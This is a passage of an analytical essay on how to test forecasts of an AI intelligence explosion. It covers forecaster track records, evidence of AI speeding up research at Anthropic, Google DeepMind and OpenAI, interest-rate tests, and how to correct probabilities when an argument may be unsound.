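Todd's review of October 2026 covers a wider range of people. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts he compared:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
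|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

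Todd's forecasts on both tests were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. Predictions about what AI would be unable to do can also be wrong. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions for the year and found that one had apparently already failed. That prediction was that AI wouldn't be able to play a video game as hard as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old.

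The title of Todd's review claims that almost everyone underestimated AI, which is a little too strong. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. So was the forecast from a separate survey by the website AI Digest, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses. The respondents expected a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the best system got 81. Todd also acknowledges that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. The review is still convincing about mathematics and revenue, because people gave many of these forecasts in advance to a panel that had set the questions.

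AI systems now make forecasts too. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This gap was tiny compared with the variation between questions, and if the teams had been equally good, a gap at least this large would have appeared by chance about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

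That history also shows the risk of extrapolating from short trends. The professionals' lead over the AI systems grew from 8.9 points in late 2024 to 17.7 and then 20.0 in the first half of 2025, but in spring 2026 it was 1.25.

### From months to decades

AI forecasters could build much longer track records than people can. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can give an AI system only the information available at some past date, have it forecast what came next, and repeat this with different instructions. But the method works only for questions that already have answers. Most takeoff forecasts are also conditional, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary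 ones.

Human forecasters also become less accurate the further ahead they predict. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is impressive, but a result about events less than a year away doesn't establish that superforecasters have any advantage on a question about 2040.

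The Persuasion Tournament tested the connection more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their views on the long-run risks, so neither sceptics nor pessimists about AI risk can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. But the test was weak because the groups differed so little in accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more worried than superforecasters about AI, and that four months of incentives to persuade each other hardly changed either group's views.

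The next large batch of questions from the tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Even if he does, we would learn who was better at forecasting AGI over eight years, but little about what follows AGI.

Correct forecasts of AI test scores support some claims about superintelligence much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score of 94 percent on FrontierMath had a 50 percent chance if an intelligence explosion is on the way, 40 percent if AI progress is fast but steady, and 2 percent if progress is slow. The score would then favour fast, steady progress over slow progress by 20 to 1, but an explosion over fast, steady progress by only 5 to 4. A forecaster who predicted the score is worth listening to on how quickly AI will improve over the next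 year or two, but the prediction is little evidence that they are right about the returns to AI research after people stop doing it.

### Why the errors changed direction

Older forecasts of human-level AI were too early, while recent forecasts of test scores were mostly too late. Part of the difference comes from when errors can be detected. Until an event happens, only forecasts that were too early can fail. With test scores, forecasts that were too low often fail first, because a low forecast for the end of 2026 fails as soon as AI passes it, while a high one can't fail until the year is over. A review written in October, like Todd's, can therefore identify forecasts that were too low but not yet those that were too high.

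The recent errors also have real causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread the scale of the test scores. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year, adding two points each year gives a forecast of 10 percent three years later, while doubling it each year gives 32 percent. On many tests, doubling gives the better forecast until the score nears the maximum.

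Both generations may have relied too much on their own recent experience. The Dartmouth organisers had just seen computers succeed at one difficult task after another, while forecasters in the early 2020s were looking back on decades of disappointed hopes. If so, the direction of the error could change again. Mowshowitz thinks many people who brought their dates forward in November 2026 should have done so months before, but he worries that some are now overreacting and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

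Both kinds of error could continue, because they concern different events. AI might keep passing tests sooner than people expect while human-level AI arrives later than they expect, if the tests don't measure the abilities that are hardest to acquire. That would fit the finding that forecasters underestimated test scores but were right about the economy, although slow adoption would explain this finding equally well.

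Todd says that people would have done well to expect what company leaders predicted for six months ahead in six to 18 months, which means multiplying the predicted wait by between one and three. Wladawsky-Berger reports that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, or one to four years from the end of 2025. Applying Todd's factor stretches that wait to between one and 12 years, which gives a corrected forecast of 2026 to 2037. This correction may be unreliable because Todd derived the factor from predictions about much nearer and smaller events.

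## What could be observed now that would count for or against the forecast?

Signs of an intelligence explosion should appear before it happens. If AI systems are going to take over AI research and speed it up, they should first do part of that research and speed it up a little. A forecaster can work backwards from the distant claim to something people can measure today.

### From a distant claim to a nearby one

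Suppose someone forecasts that an intelligence explosion will begin by 2029. If so, four things should happen on the way:

1. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies.
2. Research speeds up by more than extra computers and staff would explain.
3. Better AI brings a bigger speed-up, so the pace keeps rising.
4. The generation time of AI systems gets shorter.

Predictions drawn from this list are useful only if a rival forecast gives them a different probability. "AI will get higher test scores in 2027" fails because people who expect steady progress predict it too. Even the first item separates the two sides poorly, since AI could write all of a company's code while its researchers wait for experiments to finish. The two sides disagree mainly about the third item. A testable version might be that test scores for the best company's AI will rise at least three times as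 fast in 2027 as in 2024 and 2025, while the company's computing power grows no faster than before.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues recommends agreeing on such signs in advance. They suggest that governments should rethink long timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers need more detail, since whether AI has nearly reached the first one depends on which tasks are used to measure it. In METR's test, AI already has even odds of completing tasks that take a person about a week, but on real work inside companies it has even odds only on tasks that take a few hours at most.

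Forecasters also have to choose between early signs and clear ones. METR (2026) points out in a July note that faster growth in capability is a lagging measure, because nobody sees it until a model already has the capability. Measures of how much AI contributes to research come earlier, but their importance is harder to judge.

### One update, worked through

Take a reader who gives a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion within five years. Before METR publishes its study of Anthropic, the reader asks how likely METR is to find that progress there has become at least 1.7 times as fast. The reader settles on 60 percent if an explosion is coming and 15 percent if it isn't. These figures are invented, but they give a probability for every combination:

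| | Explosion coming | No explosion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the speed-up | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| METR doesn't find it | 8% | 68% | 76% |

If METR finds the speed-up, the reader's probability of an explosion rises from 20 to 50 percent (12 out of 24). If METR doesn't find it, the probability falls to 10.5 percent (8 out of 76). The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each finding is, is still 20 percent. Anyone who would count the speed-up as evidence for the forecast therefore has to count its absence as evidence against it.

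But "no explosion" covers very different futures. The reader's 80 percent might consist of 50 percent for steady progress and 30 percent for a one-off surge, in which heavy spending or a backlog of unused ideas speeds things up for a year or two. If the finding has a 3 percent chance under steady progress and a 35 percent chance under a surge, the combined chance of no explosion and the finding is still 12 percent. After the finding, the reader gives an explosion 50 percent, a surge 44 and steady progress 6. The finding counts heavily against steady progress, but it favours an explosion over a surge by less than two to one.

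### The speed-up at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. They plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

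The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself had expected roughly what METR found, so he changed his mind very little.

The dispute is about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not produce the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but in METR's view they could not have kept it going for so long. Naam partly disagrees, thinking that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find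 that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. We would expect a lower figure if part of the gain was catching up.

METR names two more weaknesses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an Argentine news report. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Readers can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the researchers who saw it were uncertain.

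A new training method could speed up progress on the tests it suits without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI fitted straight and hyperbolic trends to four measures of AI capability and tested them on data it had held back. Three of the measures had accelerated, at about the time companies began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not been training for such conditions. If a new training method caused a surge at Anthropic, tests unlike the company's training tasks should show a smaller speed-up, which outsiders could check on the released models.

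### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the main figures from Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to AI agents grew from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. The lab also surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and concluded that the AI research process as a whole had not sped up significantly.

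This counts against the expectation that AI-written code would bring a matching speed-up. It fits the objection that bottlenecks other than coding hold research back, since people still chose the research direction, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed.

The lab's null result is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. Its index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 percent speed-up was not statistically significant, but a few months of noisy data would often fail to reveal a real speed-up of that size. Suppose a null result had a 60 percent chance if an explosion is coming and an 85 percent chance otherwise. A reader who had put the probability of an explosion at 50 percent would then lower it to about 41 percent. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more investment and computing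 power. That explanation is as hard for outsiders to check as METR's explanation for Anthropic.

Google's leaders have sounded bolder. In the same week as the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping create their successors. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, went further and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

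These statements can all be true. In Ord's broad sense, recursive self-improvement includes small amounts of help, and the gains Kavukcuoglu meant may have come after the period the safety report covers. But he gave no figure that could be compared with the 0.118, and a company that wants to impress customers has reason to make such a remark whether or not progress has accelerated, so his remark should change a reader's estimate very little. A safety report has its own bias, because finding a speed-up could oblige the lab to take expensive precautions. An updated index, calculated in the same way, would be better evidence than either.

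### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later train it for particular skills. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how they measure pretraining. For each piece of a text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The average of these values is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

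OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict its own code. The loss, which is lower when predictions are better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the typical probability given to the correct next piece of code rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to data for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

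OpenAI had kept these numbers private, so nobody had published a forecast of them. Raschka had argued that pretraining was not plateauing, and the data support that view. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, suggested that the fall would slow. Someone who expected AI to speed up AI research could have predicted the opposite, but so could someone who knew that OpenAI was about to use far more computing power for pretraining.

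Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more detailed version of this explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, progress surged because OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas and spare computing power all at once. gw reasonably treats this as the default explanation.

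The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits to having little test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the later models would look worse than they were. Progress before 2026 would then seem slower than it was, and the ratio of seven would be too high.

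Loss also misses much of what makes AI capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss has risen about half as fast as the best models' capability overall. If a company moves effort from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, its losses will fall faster even if its overall progress doesn't speed up. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the loss curve of Anthropic's models, so outsiders can begin to compare companies.

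The next few points on OpenAI's graph should show whether the loss is still falling at the new rate. At that rate it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. If the company has been using up a backlog, the fall should slow down once the backlog is gone. If AI is now finding the improvements, the fall should continue at the new rate or speed up without an unusual increase in computing power. A graph of the losses against the computation used in training, which Raschka would like to see, would help most to tell the two explanations apart.

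Pachocki also expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. This prediction is much harder to test, because almost any impressive new ability could count as a success. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Choosing experiments

If scarce computing power for experiments holds AI research back, better judgement about which experiments to run would ease the shortage. Many people doubted that AI would acquire such judgement soon, because a program can't check quickly whether a research direction was good.

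*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

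This result counts against the view that research judgement would remain beyond AI's reach. It also matters for growth models, because greater efficiency has the same effect as extra computers for experiments. The evidence is still narrow. Recruited experts may know less about the eight tasks, or have less at stake, than people who work on similar problems every day. AI may also do better on tasks that can be finished within a short study than on a two-year research programme.

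The trend can't continue for long on the same tasks. Doubling every three months multiplies efficiency by 16 in a year, which would make AI 37 times as efficient as the best human attempt by autumn 2027. If the expert needed 40 experiments for a task, AI would have to manage with about one. A useful follow-up would therefore use longer tasks and check whether companies that rely on AI's choices need less computing power for each improvement.

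METR tried a different measure, the largest budget at which an AI agent still gets more research done for the money than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent of speed-up. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Two older ones made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent. At best, AI was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. The figure for people is very rough because most of the contestants' time went into ideas that failed. The AI models also started from a program that people had already optimised heavily. But repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether AI is taking over larger pieces of research, months before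 any effect appears in a company's products.

### What the "normal technology" view predicts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

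Much of this is compatible with an explosion forecast. Both sides expect rising test scores, and both can explain why most offices have changed little so far. To test one against the other, we have to find events that one side expects and the other doesn't. The predictions here are extracted from the two positions, so the authors might word them differently:

| What to observe | Explosion forecast | Normal-technology view | Late 2026 |
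|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between checkable and open-ended tasks | closes as AI takes over research | stays wide or grows | mixed evidence |
| AI against teams of trained forecasters | AI pulls far ahead | no meaningful lead | a tie |
| Pace of progress once AI does most AI research | keeps rising | may rise, without leading to superintelligence | not yet testable |
| The economy after AI can do most office work | changes within a few years | changes over decades | not yet testable |

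In company data, AI does far worse on real work than on METR's test, and Naam finds that the difference is growing. This is evidence for a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. *TasteVal* is evidence against the gap if choosing experiments counts as open-ended, and anyone who believes in the gap should say in advance whether it does. Otherwise, they could reclassify each open-ended task that AI learns as checkable, and no progress would count as closing the gap.

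In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They are right so far, but the professionals' lead over AI systems shrank from 20 points per question to almost nothing in a year, so the prediction is now at real risk. A large and lasting lead for AI would count against their claim that human performance in such fields is already close to the limit. It would be much weaker evidence about how quickly an office or a hospital can reorganise its work.

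The third row matters most for the forecast of an explosion, and the view is least definite there. If automated research made progress ten times as fast for three years but the economy barely changed, defenders of the view could say they had been right about the pace of economic effects, even though the forecast explosion had also happened. The view would be easier to test if it set a limit, for example that progress on open-ended tasks will never stay above three times its 2025 pace for a whole year.

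### Interest rates

Financial markets offer a test that doesn't require access to AI companies, as Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish explain in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People save partly because they expect extra money to be useful later. Someone who expects to be many times richer in ten years, or dead, has little reason to save today. If many investors held either belief, they would lend less and borrowers would have to offer more interest, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise.

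In the simplest version, the real rate equals ρ + γg. Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 0.5 percent, g at 1.5 percent and γ at 1, the rate is 2 percent. Now suppose that investors see some chance of consumption growing by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, during the last five of the next ten years, or else some chance of extinction within ten years. The interest rate on a ten-year loan should then be:

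| Chance that investors give it | Explosive growth | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 8.9% |

The test can therefore detect a widespread belief that an explosion is likely, but not a belief that it has a 5 percent chance, because real interest rates often move by half a percentage point for ordinary reasons.

The real rate on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1 percent at the end of 2021 to about 2 percent in mid-2025. Most of the rise happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation, so it doesn't show that investors had come to expect an explosion. If most investors gave even odds to an explosion within ten years, the rate would probably be higher than 2 percent. The current rate could be consistent with a smaller chance, roughly 10 percent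 if the rate would otherwise have been 1 percent. The US Treasury publishes the rate every working day, so anyone can repeat the test.

Economists have disputed whether expected growth affects interest rates, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that across many countries, higher growth expectations came with higher long-term real rates. Two other objections are harder to answer. People who expect AI to take their jobs and enrich its owners may save more, which would push rates down. Heavy borrowing by governments or by companies building data centres pushes rates up even if nobody expects a growth explosion.

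Most importantly, the test shows what investors believe, and they could be wrong. Defenders of market prices usually argue that anyone who knows better can profit by correcting them. Someone who expects an explosion, for example, could borrow for thirty years at today's rates. But the profit might take years to arrive, and it would be worth little to someone who expected to become extremely rich or die soon. Few people would bet enough to move government bond prices, so low rates are only modest evidence against an explosion. A sharp rise in long-term real rates, with no change in inflation, government borrowing or investment, would be stronger evidence for one.

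### Honest revision and escape

Every test described so far fails if the forecaster can change the forecast after seeing the result, most easily by moving the date. Moving the date can be honest. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each year until it does, with even odds within two years, will always put the median two years ahead. But under that model, the chance of two years without superintelligence is only 50 percent, and the chance of ten years without it is 1 in 32. A forecaster who still says "two years" by then has ignored strong evidence for slower models.

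A change of definition is harder to spot. The AI Futures Project has given dates for a superhuman coder, then for an automated coder, and then for a superhuman AI researcher. The changes look like honest revision because the group published its reasons, kept its old forecasts available for others to grade, and moved its dates both later and earlier. Readers could compare the forecasts more easily if the group also gave a date for the old milestone with each new model.

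Anthropic now faces a similar test. According to 80,000 Hours, the company had committed to specific precautions by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that line. METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly on the line, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic might have good reasons to define the line more precisely, but they should be reasons it could have given before it knew the result, and the new definition should be one its models could fail.

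Secrecy can also keep a forecast from being tested. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Both may be true, but without the details outsiders can't judge how strong the case is. The company could still publish a prediction now, such as its index score for next June, and METR could later confirm the result without revealing how the company achieved it.

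Sceptics can also protect their view from evidence. Someone who said that AI could never solve an important open problem in mathematics, and who now says that mathematics was never a good test of insight, has changed the definition after their prediction failed. Someone who calls every acceleration a temporary surge can't be proved wrong unless they say how long a surge lasts. Anyone who thinks the speed-up at Anthropic came from spending and catching up could write down now the month by which they expect it to have faded.

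## How much confidence is left when the argument itself may be wrong?

A forecast can have consistent probabilities, a carefully checked model and a list of signs to watch for, and still rest on a mistake that nobody has noticed. If an argument gives superintelligence a 99 percent chance of arriving by some date, the 99 percent holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely, and put it into a formula:

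P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the forecast event, and A is the claim that the argument for it is sound. The argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. The reader still has to estimate P(A) and P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound.

Suppose an argument gives superintelligence a 99 percent chance. A reader who thinks the argument is 60 percent likely to be sound, and would otherwise give superintelligence a 5 percent chance, gets 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 61 percent. If a sceptic's argument instead gives superintelligence a 0.1 percent chance, and the reader is equally confident in that argument, the result is 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1 percent. This is about 20 times the sceptic's figure, which matters to someone deciding how much to spend on precautions, even though the most likely outcome is the same.

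| The argument's own figure | 60% sound, 5% otherwise | 60% sound, 30% otherwise | 95% sound, 5% otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 71% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 12% | 0.35% |

Raising the probability that the argument gives its conclusion from 99 to 99.99 percent would add less than one point to the overall 61 percent, while raising the chance that the argument is sound from 60 to 70 percent would add more than nine. Forecasters who have reached a strong conclusion therefore gain more from checking their assumptions than from refining their numbers.

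The "otherwise" figure is the probability the reader would give the conclusion without the argument. It should rarely be zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It also has to cover futures that nobody has described. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suspects that forecasters are not considering the true account of AI's future, since most observers failed to predict the rise of language models.

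### Where an argument can fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, each with a historical example:

- The theory is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- The model leaves something out. In 1954 an American nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.
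- The calculation contains a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A forecast of a software-only explosion might use Jones's law of how researchers produce ideas as its theory. The model adds the assumptions that AI does all the research and never runs short of computing power for experiments, and the calculation is the code. If a reader gives the theory an 80 percent chance of being adequate, the model an 80 percent chance given an adequate theory, and the code a 95 percent chance of being correct, the argument has about a 61 percent chance of being sound. The 95 percent may be too high, since Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in roughly 88 percent of spreadsheets.

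Expert reviewers can miss a flaw in an argument for years. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived natural collisions of the same kind. This overlooked an observation selection effect, because no one could be living on a planet that had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the oversight. Their new estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up.

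Some forecasters already make this kind of correction. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, gives the model's results separately from the project members' own views. Lifland expected the automated coder to arrive about a year and a half later than the model did, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes or underestimate shortages of training data. Lifland also moved the date by which it has a 90 percent chance of arriving from 2062 to 2085.

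Lifland and colleagues reported in the group's August 2026 update that Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave the automated coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90 percent chance by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent. The formula gives the same reduced figures if the model has an 80 percent chance of being right and the chances if it is wrong are 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035. These three inputs are invented, but if forecasters stated their own, readers could object to a particular one.

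The correction could itself be wrong, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the probability rises to about one in a million. Someone who thinks the correction is 90 percent likely to be wrong should still put the probability at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

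### Counting the same evidence once

A second argument helps if it can be sound even when the first is not. Suppose two sceptical arguments each imply a 0.1 percent chance of superintelligence, and each has a 40 percent chance of being unsound. Suppose also that the chance of superintelligence is 5 percent if neither is sound. If their flaws are unrelated, there is only a 16 percent chance that both are unsound. As long as one sound argument is enough, adding the second lowers the probability of superintelligence from 2.1 to 0.9 percent. If both assume that AI research can't get around a shortage of experiments, they may fail together, and the second adds almost nothing.

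Physicists designed arguments of this kind to show that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth by making a black hole, with each argument assuming that the one before it has failed. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate. If they are wrong, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would have done visible damage long ago. If that is wrong too, the survival of very dense stars shows that the black hole would grow too slowly to be dangerous.

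Evidence about superintelligence is seldom so well separated:

| Evidence | What it draws on | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | published research, new products, earlier writers | researchers' knowledge of their own fields |
| Prediction markets | surveys, models, news of new products | quick reactions, sometimes with money at stake |
| Growth and trend models | test scores, computing power, the modellers' guesses | assumptions that others can check |
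| Company investment | managers' forecasts, sales, fear of rivals | private information, and the computers themselves |

Suppose a reader gives superintelligence by some date a 20 percent chance, and each of the four kinds of evidence (coherence arguments, growth models, analogies and expert opinion) would be three times as likely if that forecast were right as if it were wrong. If the four are independent, the reader can multiply the odds by three four times and reach 95 percent. If they all reflect the same news, the reader can multiply only once and reaches 43 percent. If they partly overlap, each item after the first might multiply the odds by 1.3, which gives 62 percent. The reader can estimate that factor by asking how surprising the item would be to someone who already knew the others.

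Sarma and colleagues are more optimistic. Surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". But they also write that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead to correlated errors. They call company investment circular evidence because the firms that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, yet they rate it "high" on a scale that is supposed to take independence into account. They also cite an "independent" European assessment that reached similar dates, but it reviewed the same evidence and RAND published both.

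Agreement between forecasting methods still has some value because it makes an error in just one of them less likely to explain the result. A faulty survey question, for example, can't explain why a market moved. But if all the forecasts moved because AI improved, a reader who has already counted that improvement as evidence should give little extra weight to the agreement.

The August update contains a smaller case of the same problem. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, the speed-up of programmers and AI companies' revenue, gave "basically the same answer, independently", and he became slightly more confident. But all three methods estimate the same input, the level of capability an automated coder needs, and the rest of the model is the same. Kokotajlo also chose the settings for all three. The group admits that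 its members may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is some evidence against a mistake in any one of the three estimates, but none against a mistake in the part of the model they share.

Double counting can also happen when people pool opinions. Suppose one forecaster's own evidence suggests 80 percent and two others' evidence suggests 20 percent each, so the average is 40. If the other two hear the first forecaster's number and move halfway towards it, they report 50, and the average rises to 60. The first forecaster's evidence now has two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two numbers, one from a person's own reading of the evidence and one that also takes account of other people's views. The first is usually more useful to publish,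 because others can combine it with their own without counting anyone's evidence twice.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about AI can influence the outcome, because it can affect how much companies spend on AI. Gordon Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, said that his law about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with it. The industry's association used the law as the baseline for its plans, so by the 1990s the steady doubling it predicted was partly a result of the forecast.

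Warnings can have a similar effect. Sempere quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but investors who are warned that a technology will be immensely powerful can also infer that it will be immensely valuable. Fisher and Severini add that this belief creates pressure to build the technology first.

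If a forecast helped to attract investment, the investors' opinion supports the forecast only to the extent that they had information of their own. The investment's effect on AI progress still counts in full, because a computer trains AI equally well whatever persuaded the company to buy it. The simplest way to avoid counting the investment twice is to include the extra computing power in the growth model and give the investors' opinion little further weight.

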